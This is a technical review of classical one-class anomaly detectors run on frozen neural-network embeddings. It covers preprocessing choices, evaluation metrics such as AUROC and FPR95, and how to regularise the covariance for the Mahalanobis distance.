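# Classical one-class detectors on frozen embeddings: Mahalanobis distance, k-nearest neighbours, LOF, isolation forest and one-class SVM

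## What the detectors are given and what they must do

Anomaly detection is the task of finding inputs that do not resemble a body of normal data. One-class methods learn from normal data alone. Five classical examples are the Mahalanobis distance, k-nearest neighbours (kNN), the local outlier factor (LOF), the isolation forest and the one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM). They all predate today's large neural networks. They take lists of numbers as input and are of little use on raw photographs or text, but a pretrained network can turn each input into an embedding, a vector of d numbers (usually a few hundred to a few thousand), for the detector to work on. The network is a frozen encoder, meaning that its weights do not change after its original training.

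### From an input to a decision

The encoder first computes embeddings for n normal inputs. The user then fits a detector to these n vectors, which form the reference set. For the Mahalanobis distance, fitting means estimating a mean and a covariance matrix, while for kNN it means little more than storing the vectors.

After that, each new input x passes through the same encoder φ. The detector converts the embedding φ(x) into one number, the anomaly score s(φ(x)), which is larger for more anomalous inputs. It flags x if the score exceeds a threshold τ. Inputs from the same source as the reference set are in-distribution (ID). The detector should flag inputs from a different source, which are called out-of-distribution (OOD). To choose τ, the user decides what false-alarm rate is tolerable and estimates the rate on a held-out set of ID embeddings that were not used for fitting.

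Text needs one more step, because a language model produces a vector for every token (a word or a piece of one). Xiao and Fan (2026) write the whole pipeline as h(Pooling(M(t))) in *Text-ADBench*, a benchmark for text anomaly detection. The model M turns the text t into token vectors, pooling combines them into one vector, for instance by averaging, and h makes the decision. For every kind of data, the detector receives only the embedding.

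In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs*, Graber, Armegioiu and colleagues (2025) tested all five detectors on embeddings from GEMS, a network that predicts how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein. They fitted the detectors to embeddings of protein–molecule pairs from GEMS's training data, then scored pairs from protein families missing from that data, such as the HIV proteases. They tuned the thresholds with out-of-distribution examples, so only the fitting was one-class.

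### Why leave the encoder alone

These detectors are appealing largely because they need little computation and no examples of anomalies. Anomalies are rare, and nobody can list in advance the ones that matter. The encoder runs once over the reference set, and fitting the detector then takes little computation compared with training a network. If a model already in service produces the embeddings, the detector adds almost no further computation.

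Ahmadian, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Novelty Detection in Pretrained Representation Space with Locally Adapted Likelihood Ratio*, point out another reason to avoid retraining. An encoder trained or fine-tuned only on normal data may become insensitive to the directions in which novelties differ, because its training does not require it to preserve them. This problem can be avoided, however. Reiss, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection Requires Better Representations*, continued training DINO, an image encoder that learned without labels, on the normal images of each task and got a small improvement over the frozen version.

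Detectors are often used to warn that a model is receiving inputs unlike its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes monitors that compare incoming data with the training data while a system runs, and alert a user or trigger a safe fallback when the two diverge. *XAI-Driven Confidence Estimation for OOD-Resilient Runtime Prediction* (2026) gives a finer-grained warning by estimating how far off a prediction may be. It uses a mixture of Gaussian distributions to divide the training embeddings into clusters, and records the model's typical prediction error in each. The estimate for a new input is based on its place among the clusters.

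The encoder was trained for some other goal. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2020), a review of the field, lists this as a drawback because anomaly scores are often worse than they could be when feature extraction is unrelated to scoring. Classical detectors on frozen features have still been hard to beat in practice, at least on images. *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* (2026) reports that kNN on frozen image features outperformed earlier detectors that learned their own features.

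### Clean data, contaminated data and class labels

Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) found in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that researchers often use names such as "anomaly detection", "novelty detection" and "OOD detection" interchangeably, even where the set-ups differ. The contents of the fitting data are a safer guide to the set-up than the name is.

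In one-class fitting on clean data, every vector in the reference set is ID. *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, a page in the user guide for the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, calls this novelty detection. The ID data may include many classes, such as forty species of bird, but the detector gets no class labels.

Fitting on contaminated data means that the reference set already contains some unlabelled anomalies, and the detector has to work despite them. scikit-learn calls this outlier detection. The difference from a clean fit matters most when anomalies resemble one another. Suppose a broken camera produces 200 nearly identical grey images. If they arrive after a clean fit, their embeddings are far from every reference embedding and score high. But when the images are part of the reference set, each has 199 close neighbours, so a density-based method scores them as normal.

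OOD detection with class labels uses more information, usually starting with a classifier trained on labelled ID data. The detector may use the classifier's predicted probabilities or its internal features. In the label-based form of Mahalanobis distance examined in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), each class has its own mean and the score is the distance to the closest one, whereas a one-class fit has a single mean for all the data. The two can behave very differently on the same embeddings, so it is hard to judge whether a published "Mahalanobis" result applies to the one-class version without knowing whether it used labels.

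The subject here is one-class fitting on clean ID data, with contamination and class labels brought in for contrast.

### Five notions of "unlike"

The detectors differ in how they measure an embedding's unlikeness to the reference set. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the embedding lies from the centre of the set, allowing for how widely the set spreads in each direction. kNN measures the embedding's distance from the nearest reference examples. LOF compares the sparsity of the embedding's surroundings with that of its neighbours' surroundings. An isolation forest cuts the space at random and scores an embedding as more unusual the fewer cuts it takes to isolate it. A one-class SVM fits a boundary around the bulk of the reference set and scores an embedding by which side of the boundary it falls on and how far from the boundary it is.

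These notions can conflict. If the reference set forms two equal clusters separated by a gap, the point midway between their centres is the mean of the whole set, so it gets the lowest possible Mahalanobis score. But its nearest neighbours are all far away, so kNN gives it a high score.

### Measuring how well a score separates

Five detectors produce scores in five different units, so comparisons mostly rely on the order of the scores. The standard measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. Take three ID inputs with scores 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and two OOD inputs with scores 0.6 and 0.9. That makes six ID–OOD pairs:

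| | ID 0.2 | ID 0.4 | ID 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD 0.6 | correct | correct | wrong |
| OOD 0.9 | correct | correct | correct |

Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half a correct pair. Only the order matters, so changing 0.9 to 900 would not change the AUROC. Random guessing gives 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means that the scores rank OOD inputs as more normal than in-distribution ones, sometimes because the sign of the score is wrong.

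FPR95 measures a detector at a single threshold, set to accept 95% of ID inputs. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector also accepts at that threshold, so lower is better. In the example, accepting two of the three ID inputs would be only 67%, so the threshold has to accept all three, which puts it at 0.7. The detector then accepts the OOD input at 0.6 and rejects the one at 0.9, giving an FPR95 of 1/2 despite a respectable AUROC of 0.83.

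The FPR in FPR95 stands for false-positive rate, and "positive" means "accepted as ID", so a false positive is an input wrongly accepted as ID. Sánchez Andreu (2026), in *Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems*, uses "false-positive rate" for the share of healthy machine recordings that a detector flags, which is the opposite mistake.

Both measures require OOD examples. The "one-class" restriction applies only to the data used to fit the detector, and testing how well it works still requires some anomalies.

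### What the encoder has to get right

All five detectors rely on the encoder to place anomalies where ID data seldom or never lie. Their scores depend on the input only through its embedding. If ID and OOD inputs produce the same distribution of embeddings, then any function of the embedding has the same distribution for both, and its AUROC is 0.5, so choosing a better k or a different kernel cannot help.

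In a case close to this, Li and colleagues trained a small image network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then used dogs as the OOD data. The features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, which the training had not required the network to separate from dogs. The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.537.

A broadly pretrained encoder should do much better with dogs, which is a large part of the case for using one, but it does not remove the problem. Li and colleagues also tested the largest DINOv2 model, pretrained on images at internet scale, with ImageNet photographs as ID data and ImageNet-OOD, a deliberately similar collection, as OOD data. They trained a linear classifier on embeddings of both kinds, whereas a one-class detector is trained only on ID data, and its AUROC was still below 95%. They call this error irreducible.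 That seems slightly too strong, since a curved boundary can catch differences that a linear classifier misses, but the result still suggests that the two sets overlap enough to be a concern. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) similarly reports that distance-based detectors in general have little trouble with OOD inputs that are very different from the ID data but lose accuracy on similar ones.

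An encoder can also preserve the difference but include so many irrelevant dimensions that a detector misses it. Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023) prove this for a toy model in *No Free Lunch*. ID embeddings follow a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, anomalies follow the same distribution shifted by Δ along one axis, and the score is the distance from the centre. The squared distance of an ID point averages d, with a standard deviation of √(2d). The shift raises the average by Δ², or Δ²/√(2d) standard deviations, which shrinks towards zero as d grows for a fixed Δ.

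A shift of three standard deviations gives an AUROC of about 0.97 in one dimension. In 768 dimensions, a common width for image encoders, the same shift adds 9 to a squared distance whose standard deviation is about 39, and the AUROC drops to about 0.56. Ahmadian and colleagues estimated that the 768-number embeddings of a DINO model vary locally in far fewer than 768 directions, so the drop is probably smaller on real embeddings, at least for kNN.

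The effect also appears outside the toy model. When Reiss and colleagues ran kNN on embeddings of car images, it was poor at detecting cars seen from an unusual angle. A linear classifier trained on the same embeddings with labelled anomalies did better, so the embeddings contained the necessary information. Li and colleagues found that keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But they needed the OOD data to find those directions, and the best choice for one OOD set made detection worse on others. Someone with only ID data can choose directions only by guessing what kind of anomaly will appear.

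Whether that guess holds depends partly on what the user wants. In their 2022 paper, Reiss and colleagues imagine two companies that monitor cars, one looking for new models and the other for odd driving. Each would count the other's discoveries as false alarms, and no single embedding suits both. Xiao and Fan tested a real case with film reviews, treating positive reviews as ID and negative ones as OOD, and averaged the AUROC of ten detectors on each of 33 embeddings. On IMDB, which contains full reviews, every average fell between 0.43 and 0.57. On SST2, which contains single sentences from reviews, the best embedding averaged 0.72. It is unclear whether the IMDB embeddings lack the reviewer's opinion or contain it but mostly reflect plot, genre and style. Either way, these detectors performed close to chance on average.

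The assumption about where the embeddings lie can hold for reasons unrelated to pretraining. Sánchez Andreu originally reported that an encoder trained on signals from gravitational-wave detectors could detect wear in machinery, with an AUROC of 0.982 on one set of vibration recordings, against 0.652 for an encoder trained on ordinary photographs. A later audit found that the embeddings had almost certainly come from a network with random weights, probably because the trained weights had failed to load. The separation was real, but it was not due to the pretraining. Running the same architecture with random weights is an easy way to test whether pretraining contributes anything.

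## Preparing the embeddings: splitting, scaling and reducing dimensions

### Choosing a layer and a pooling rule

A deep network computes vectors at every layer, and the user's choice of which to treat as the embedding can greatly affect detection. In *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020) applied the Mahalanobis distance to features from EfficientNet-B4, an image classifier, to detect defects in MVTec AD, a benchmark of product photographs. The AUROC rose from 0.603 at the first of nine levels to 0.967 at the seventh, then fell to 0.931 at the ninth. Euclidean distance from the mean did best at the ninth level, with 0.833, so the best layer may depend on the detector.

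A network's final layer can be too specialised to its training task. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens, 2026) therefore tried every layer of CodeBERT, a language model for source code. Intermediate layers gave the best separation, with a mean AUROC of 0.739.

Both searches needed OOD examples, which a one-class user doesn't have. One hedge is to use all the layers. Rippel and colleagues got 0.948 by summing the Mahalanobis distances from the nine levels.

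With text, the user also has to choose how to pool the token vectors. Xiao and Fan compared the mean of the vectors with the end-of-sequence token's vector. On average over twelve datasets and ten detectors, the end-of-sequence vector scored higher for six of nine language-model variants, but it scored lower for one version of LLaMA-3 (0.683 against 0.713).

### Splitting the normal data

The ID data needs to be split into three separate parts: a reference set to fit the transforms and the detector, a second part to set the threshold, and a third to test the result.

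Reference vectors are unsuitable for setting a threshold because the detector has already been fitted to them. In kNN, each one is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero, unless the software excludes it. The problem is subtler for the Mahalanobis distance. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (Ahnouch and Elaachak, 2026) points out that if the mean and covariance are estimated from the same vectors that are then scored, the average squared distance equals the dimension d exactly, whatever the distribution. New vectors from the same source lie further out on average. For Gaussian data with 5,000 reference vectors in 768 dimensions, the average squared distance is 768 for the reference vectors and about 908 for new ones. The standard deviations are only about 36 and 50, so a threshold that accepts 95% of the reference vectors would reject roughly 95% of new normal inputs.

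Duplicates cause a similar error, so they should be removed before the split. If a copy of a reference image lands in the test part, its kNN score is zero, and the AUROC looks better than it should. Ievtushenko and colleagues used pairs of functions, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw repaired. They compared hashes of the code and removed the whole pair if either function duplicated another snippet.

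A hash finds only exact copies. Two neighbouring frames of a video have different hashes but nearly the same embedding, so a random split will scatter near-copies across all three parts. Keeping each video, patient or machine within one part is safer, at least if the detector will be used on new ones. Ievtushenko and colleagues also criticise random splits in their field, because the training and test data tend to share projects, time periods and styles of repair.

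Every mean, standard deviation and principal direction should come from the reference set alone. The user then applies the same values to the other two parts and to all later inputs. Graber and colleagues did this before fitting their five detectors.

Including anomalies in the estimate is especially harmful because they increase the measured variance along the direction that separates them from the normal data. Suppose a tight cluster of anomalies makes up a share ε of the data. However far away the cluster lies, its squared distance from the mean along that direction, in units of the measured variance, stays below (1 − ε)/ε. If ε is 10%, the limit is 9, which the random variation across 768 dimensions can easily hide.

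*Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) tests whitening on photographs of sparrows with 15 birds of other kinds mixed in. Whitening the embeddings with the covariance of this contaminated set lowered the AUROC from 0.980 to 0.882. The test compares only whitening with no whitening, so part of the loss may come from whitening itself rather than from the contamination.

### Four transforms and their order

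Let z be an embedding, μ the reference mean and σⱼ the standard deviation of coordinate j. The reference covariance Σ factors as UΛUᵀ. The columns of U are the principal directions, and the diagonal of Λ holds the variance along each of them, largest first. The four common transforms are then:

- Standardisation: zⱼ → (zⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ
- Length normalisation: z → z/‖z‖
- Principal component analysis (PCA): z → Uᵣᵀ(z − μ), where Uᵣ is the first r columns of U
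- Whitening: z → Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ(z − μ)

Standardisation gives every coordinate a spread of 1 but does not remove the correlations between them. Whitening does both. The length of a whitened vector is the original vector's Mahalanobis distance from the mean. PCA rotates the data and keeps the r directions in which it varies most.

Length normalisation needs no fitting and keeps only the direction of each vector. For two vectors u and v of length 1, ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2cos(u, v), so Euclidean distance and cosine similarity pick the same nearest neighbours.

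Both standardisation and whitening divide by a measured spread, which may be zero or close to it. Ievtushenko and colleagues added 0.00001 to every variance before whitening. Rippel and colleagues found that standardised distances often failed on features from ResNet, another image classifier, because its activation function had clipped some features to zero on normal images. One fix is to leave such features unscaled. Dropping them is riskier, because a feature that is always zero on normal data may be the best warning of an anomaly when it takes a nonzero value on a new input.

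The order of length normalisation and standardisation also matters. For example, a reference set with mean (10, 0) and a standard deviation of 1 in both coordinates might contain the embeddings (9, 0), (11, 0) and (12, 0). Normalising length first maps all three to (1, 0), and later standardisation cannot separate them. Standardising first gives (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), which length normalisation then maps to (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 0).

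Normalising vectors to unit length before whitening removes their distance from the origin, which is often no great loss. If they are normalised after whitening, they lose their distance from the mean of the normal data, so a vector ten standard deviations out becomes identical to one that was half a standard deviation out in the same direction. This would make the Mahalanobis distance useless, because after full whitening the vector's length is the score, but kNN can still work. Ievtushenko and colleagues got their 0.739 by whitening first and then using cosine similarity, which ignores length.

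### Which transforms change which detectors

Some of these steps have no effect on some detectors. The table shows whether each transform can change how a detector ranks inputs, assuming the user refits the detector afterwards. "Rotation" includes PCA that keeps every component.

| Detector | Uniform scaling | Rotation | Standardisation | Full whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, unregularised | No: the covariance scales too | No: the covariance rotates too | No: the covariance absorbs it | No: the covariance absorbs it |
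| Mahalanobis, λ added to the diagonal | Yes, unless λ scales with the variance | No: λ is the same in every direction | Yes: λ stays fixed while the variances change | Yes: all variances become equal, so λ stops affecting the order |
| kNN and LOF, Euclidean | No: all distances grow by one factor | No: distances stay the same | Yes: coordinates get new weights | Yes: directions get new weights |
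| Isolation forest | No: the cuts scale too | Yes: the cuts follow the axes | No: each cut scales with its coordinate | Yes: whitening includes a rotation |
| One-class SVM, RBF kernel | Yes, unless the kernel width scales too | No: the kernel uses only distances | Yes: the distances change unevenly | Yes: the distances change unevenly |

For the isolation forest, "no" means the random trees have the same distribution as before, though two runs with different random seeds will still give slightly different results. The RBF kernel measures similarity as exp(−γ‖u − v‖²), where γ sets the width, so multiplying every coordinate by c has no effect if the user also divides γ by c².

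The first row follows from a short calculation. Replace each z by Az + b, where A is any invertible matrix. The mean becomes Aμ + b and the covariance becomes AΣAᵀ. The new squared distance is

(z − μ)ᵀAᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹A(z − μ) = (z − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ),

which is the old one. Standardising before an unregularised Mahalanobis distance is therefore wasted effort, apart from any gain in numerical accuracy. The argument needs a covariance that has an inverse, and so more reference vectors than dimensions.

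Adding λ to the diagonal breaks the cancellation, because AΣAᵀ + λI no longer factors in the same way. Graber and colleagues standardised before adding λ, so the standardisation had an effect. Rippel and colleagues used shrinkage, which mixes the covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix matched to the average variance. Uniform scaling does not affect this version, but standardisation still does.

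The table omits length normalisation because it can change how all five detectors rank inputs, unless the encoder already outputs vectors of equal length. It also omits PCA that drops components with nonzero variance, for the same reason.

### Whether to standardise

Standardisation can change which reference examples count as close for kNN, LOF and the one-class SVM. Suppose the embeddings have two coordinates, with standard deviations of 100 and 1 across the reference set. A new input lies at (0, 0), and there are two reference points, A and B.

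| | Raw position | Raw distance | Standardised position | Standardised distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (60, 0.2) | 60.0 | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.63 |
| B | (10, 3) | 10.4 | (0.1, 3) | 3.00 |

B is the nearest neighbour before standardisation, and A is the nearest afterwards. Which result is better depends on whether the second coordinate contains useful information.

The reason to standardise is that real embeddings can look like this example. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) studied the token vectors of four language models and found that one to five coordinates often dominated both cosine similarity and Euclidean distance in the later layers. In the last layer of XLNet, one coordinate averaged 180 while the others averaged about zero. In the eleventh layer of BERT, removing a single coordinate changed the cosine similarities so much that the original and new values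 shared less than 5% of their variance.

The dominant coordinates had no matching influence on the models' predictions, so giving them so much weight is hard to justify. Standardisation also brought the similarities closer to human judgements of which words are alike.

However, Timkey and van Schijndel tested word similarity, and the size of the problem varies by encoder. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) compared the ranking of cosine similarities before and after standardisation. For SBERT, an encoder made for whole sentences, the rank correlation was at least 0.95 on all four test sets. For the language model LLaMA2, it was 0.65 on one set and above 0.9 on the other three.

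The user can check this without any examples of anomalies. Coordinate j contributes a share σⱼ²/(σ₁² + … + σ_d²) of the average squared distance between two reference vectors. In the example above, the first coordinate's share is 99.99%. If a handful of the 768 coordinates account for most of the total, distances between raw embeddings largely ignore the rest. A large mean does not affect Euclidean distance, because it cancels when one vector is subtracted from another, but it does distort cosine similarity and length normalisation.

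Standardising by default can amplify noise, because it gives low-variance coordinates the same weight as high-variance ones. A coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.01, for example, may contain only noise. Whitening has a stronger effect because it equalises variance in every direction, not just along each coordinate. In the embeddings Ahnouch and Elaachak examined, the leading directions accounted for 66–69% of the squared length before whitening and 9–27% after it.

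But a coordinate that varies little in normal data isn't necessarily noise. Ahnouch and Elaachak also found that the Mahalanobis distance gets nearly all of its OOD signal from the directions with the least variance. The objection is strongest for kNN on embeddings with many uninformative coordinates, and weaker where anomalies break a pattern that normal data follows closely.

Rippel and colleagues measured the distance from the mean with and without standardisation. Standardising raised the AUROC at all nine levels of the network, by 0.8 to 7.1 percentage points. At the seventh level, the AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.851, while the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.967. Most of the gap there seems to come from correlations between features, which standardisation doesn't change. They didn't run the same test with kNN.

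Researchers haven't settled on one practice. Graber and colleagues standardised the embeddings for all five detectors. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Anomaly Scores for Efficient and Accurate Anomaly Detection*, chose a preparation to suit each method, using raw embeddings for LOF and the isolation forest, and length-normalised ones for kNN and for a Mahalanobis distance based on a mixture of Gaussians. They cite evidence, including the Mahalanobis++ experiments, that length normalisation helps distance-based scores. Skipping standardisation makes no difference to the isolation forest, but it can change LOF's results. When kNN and LOF get different inputs, a gap between their results could come from the detector or from the preparation.

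Many users will keep their software's defaults. In PyOD, a Python library of anomaly detectors, the EmbeddingOD class connects an encoder to a detector. According to PyOD's *Text and Image Detectors*, standardisation is on by default and PCA is off, but the page recommends PCA for embeddings above 1,000 dimensions with distance-based detectors such as kNN and LOF. Zhao's *Source code for pyod.models.embedding* shows that the class standardises before applying PCA without whitening, and fits both on the training embeddings only.

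EmbeddingOD does not normalise the length of embeddings itself. PyOD's *Utility Functions* shows that normalisation is also off by default in the library's main text encoder. The recommendation about PCA does not seem strict, since PyOD's "best" preset for images runs kNN on 1,024-dimensional embeddings without PCA.

### When PCA discards the evidence

PCA makes neighbour searches faster and covariance matrices easier to estimate. However, it keeps the directions along which normal data varies most, and anomalies may differ from normal data along the directions it discards.

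Suppose a factory photographs the same metal part thousands of times under changing light. The leading directions of the embeddings will mostly reflect the lighting. The part's shape hardly varies, so PCA drops the low-variance direction that encodes it, and a bent part then looks normal.

Rippel and colleagues measured how much reducing dimensions harms detection, using the 272-dimensional embeddings from the seventh level of EfficientNet-B4. They fitted the Mahalanobis distance first to only the leading principal components, then to only the trailing ones.

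| Components kept | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All 272 | 0.967 |
| Leading, with 99% of the variance | 0.934 |
| Leading, with 95% of the variance | 0.871 |
| Trailing, with 1% of the variance | 0.961 |
| Trailing, with 0.01% of the variance (about 16 components) | 0.896 |

About 16 directions with almost no variance did better than the leading directions that held 95% of the variance. Even keeping 99% of the variance lowered the AUROC at all nine levels.

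The defects in MVTec AD are often subtle, which may favour the trailing directions, but a similar pattern appears with ordinary photographs. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) studied a ResNet classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The first nine principal components were enough to classify the images with 94.1% accuracy, the same as with all 512. The other 503 gave only 20.5%, but OOD images varied more along them than normal images did.

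PCA harms some detectors more than others. Suppose an anomaly lies ten standard deviations out along a direction that holds 0.01% of the total variance V. This adds 100 to its squared Mahalanobis distance but only 0.01V to its squared Euclidean distance, and two random reference vectors are on average 2V apart in squared Euclidean distance. The anomaly would barely change the kNN score on raw embeddings, so removing the direction with PCA makes little difference to kNN. When there are too many dimensions for the Mahalanobis distance, regularising the covariance is usually safer than dropping the trailing components.

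PCA does less harm when anomalies differ from normal data along directions in which normal data also varies a lot. This might be true of a new kind of object if the encoder's main directions separate kinds of object. With only ID data, the user again has to guess which case applies, and the percentage of variance kept doesn't help.

Another option is to score inputs by the part that PCA throws away. *SubspaceAD* (2026) fits PCA to features from patches of a few normal images and uses the squared residual as the anomaly score:

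s(z) = ‖(z − μ) − UᵣUᵣᵀ(z − μ)‖².

The score is zero for any vector that the r retained directions can reproduce exactly, and it grows with the vector's distance from their subspace. In the factory example, the bent part would stand out and a change in the lighting would not. The method's blind spot is the opposite of ordinary PCA's, since an input can lie very far out along a retained direction and still score zero.

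## Fitting the Mahalanobis distance and regularising its covariance

A PCA residual ignores the directions along which normal data varies most. The Mahalanobis distance uses every direction, but gives the most weight to those along which normal data varies least. To fit it, the user estimates the mean μ and the d × d covariance matrix Σ of the n reference embeddings. A new embedding z then gets the score

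s(z) = (z − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ).

### What the score measures

Let vᵢ be the variance of the reference set along its i-th principal direction, and yᵢ the distance of z from the mean along that direction. The score is then a sum:

s(z) = y₁²/v₁ + y₂²/v₂ + … + y_d²/v_d.

Each term is the squared distance from the mean along one direction, measured in standard deviations, so s(z) is the squared length of the whitened vector. Suppose the mean is at the origin and the two directions have variances 4 and 0.01. The point (4, 0) lies two standard deviations from the mean and scores 4. The point (0, 0.5) is much closer to the mean in Euclidean distance, but it lies five standard deviations away and scores 25.

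The score can also be read as a density. For a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ,

log p(z) = −½ [s(z) + log det Σ + d log 2π].

Only s(z) depends on the input, so the inputs with the highest scores have the lowest density. If the embeddings are Gaussian and μ and Σ are known exactly, s(z) follows a chi-squared distribution with mean d and standard deviation √(2d).

Many papers take the square root of s(z), which leaves the ranking unchanged, and therefore also the AUROC and FPR95. The choice matters only when scores are added together, as in *TrustMix* (2026), which averages the distance over several blocks of a network.

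Combining layers is useful because the best single layer can differ between tasks. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, trained a classifier on chest X-rays without medical devices and used scans showing pacemakers as OOD data. The AUROC was 0.571 at the last hidden layer and 0.751 at the best layer. When they trained on men's scans and used women's as OOD data, the figures were 0.556 and 0.722, with a different best layer. An equal-weight sum over all layers except the last hidden one reached 0.714 and 0.703, respectively. However, they needed OOD data to show that the last hidden layer was worth excluding.

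### Versions with and without class labels

Lee and colleagues proposed the label-based version, with a separate mean μ_c for each class c, in 2018. Ren and colleagues followed in 2021 with the relative Mahalanobis distance. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, describe both, and the formulas are as follows:

| Version | Score | Needs labels |
|---|---|---|
| One global Gaussian | (z − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ) | No |
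| Class means, shared covariance | The smallest (z − μ_c)ᵀΣ_w⁻¹(z − μ_c) over all classes c | Yes |
| Relative | The class-means score minus the global score | Yes |

Σ_w is the covariance of the embeddings after subtracting each one's class mean. The relative version has no one-class form, because with a single class the class-means score equals the global score and their difference is zero for every input.

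The global and class-means scores can perform surprisingly similarly. Kamoi and Kobayashi compared them in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, using a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) as OOD data. Both scores had an AUROC of 0.939.

This is probably because the global covariance equals Σ_w plus the covariance of the class means. Ten class means span at most nine directions, so the two matrices agree on the other 503 of the network's 512 dimensions. With a thousand classes, the means could affect every direction, and the agreement might well disappear.

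### Too few reference vectors

In practice Σ is unknown, and the user replaces it with the sample covariance

S = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)(zᵢ − z̄)ᵀ,

where z̄ is the mean of the reference vectors. After subtraction of their mean, n vectors span at most n − 1 dimensions. If n is at most d, there is therefore at least one direction in which S has zero variance, and S has no inverse.

When the covariance matrix is singular, some software uses a pseudoinverse, which gives zero weight to directions in which the reference vectors did not vary. A new input can therefore move any distance along those directions without changing its score.

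Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured how much a poor covariance estimate hurts detection on requests to a voice assistant. They fine-tuned a language model on five examples of each kind of request, then scored requests of unknown kinds using class means. The AUROC was 0.850 when they estimated the covariance from 60 vectors in 768 dimensions, and 0.989 when they kept the same fine-tuning but used about 30,000 vectors. The embeddings therefore already contained the information needed for detection, and the lower score came from the poor covariance estimate.

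Having more than d vectors makes S invertible, but its inverse can still be inaccurate. Sampling error makes the largest estimated variances too large and the smallest too small. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, the estimates range from about (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))². For 768 dimensions and 1,000 vectors, this is 0.015 to 3.5. The score divides by the variance, so the direction with the smallest estimate is weighted about 65 times too heavily. With 10,000 vectors, the range narrows to 0.52 to 1.63.

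### The gap between fitted and new points

The same error causes the gap between the scores of reference vectors and those of new normal inputs. For Gaussian data, the size of this gap has an exact formula.

Summing the scores of the reference vectors gives

Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)ᵀS⁻¹(zᵢ − z̄) = tr(S⁻¹ · (n − 1)S) = d(n − 1).

Their mean score is therefore d(n − 1)/n, whatever the distribution of the data. (It is exactly d if S divides by n instead of n − 1.)

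A new ID vector z is independent of z̄ and S. The error in z̄ adds a little to the spread, so z − z̄ has covariance (1 + 1/n)Σ. The inverse of S is also too large on average. For Gaussian data with n > d + 2,

E[S⁻¹] = ((n − 1)/(n − d − 2)) Σ⁻¹.

Multiplying the two and taking the trace gives the mean score of new ID points:

E[s(z)] = (1 + 1/n) · d(n − 1)/(n − d − 2).

For d = 768, the two means are:

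| n | Mean score, reference set | Mean score, new ID points | Separation kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 767 | 3,339 | 48% |
| 2,000 | 768 | 1,249 | 78% |
| 5,000 | 768 | 908 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 768 | 832 | 96% |
| 50,000 | 768 | 780 | 99% |

With 1,000 vectors, a threshold taken from the reference set would reject practically every new normal input.

The gap alone would not lower the AUROC, because the ID and OOD inputs in a test are both new, so their scores rise together. To show the harm to the ranking, the last column compares how far a slightly shifted OOD point stands out from the random variation among new ID points with how far it would stand out if Σ were known. The ratio is about √(1 − d/n), because the random variation grows faster than the effect of the shift.

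Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) found the same pattern in simulations with 2,000 dimensions, reported in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*. With 5,000 reference vectors, they could recognise an input as OOD only if its distance (the square root of s) exceeded about 62. With 20,000 vectors, a distance of 50 was enough. The formula gives a distance of about 58 for the average new ID point in the first case and 47 in the second.

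Real embeddings can behave even worse. Rippel and colleagues set a threshold from the chi-squared distribution that should have flagged 0.3% of normal product photographs, but it flagged 99.8%. Adding many altered copies of the training images reduced this to 13.5% for one small network, still about 45 times the target.

### Regularising the covariance

#### Adding a constant to the diagonal

The simplest remedy is to replace Σ with Σ + λI. This adds λ to the variance in every direction:

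s_λ(z) = y₁²/(v₁ + λ) + … + y_d²/(v_d + λ).

A large variance hardly changes, while a variance far below λ becomes roughly λ. In the earlier example, with variances 4 and 0.01, λ = 0.1 is enough to reverse the ranking:

| Point | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.1 | Squared Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.5) | 25 | 2.27 | 0.25 |
| (4, 0) | 4 | 3.90 | 16 |

Which ranking is better depends on whether the variance of 0.01 reflects a pattern that normal data follows closely or is an accident of a small reference set. In the first case, λ = 0.1 hides a clear violation of the pattern, and in the second it removes a false alarm.

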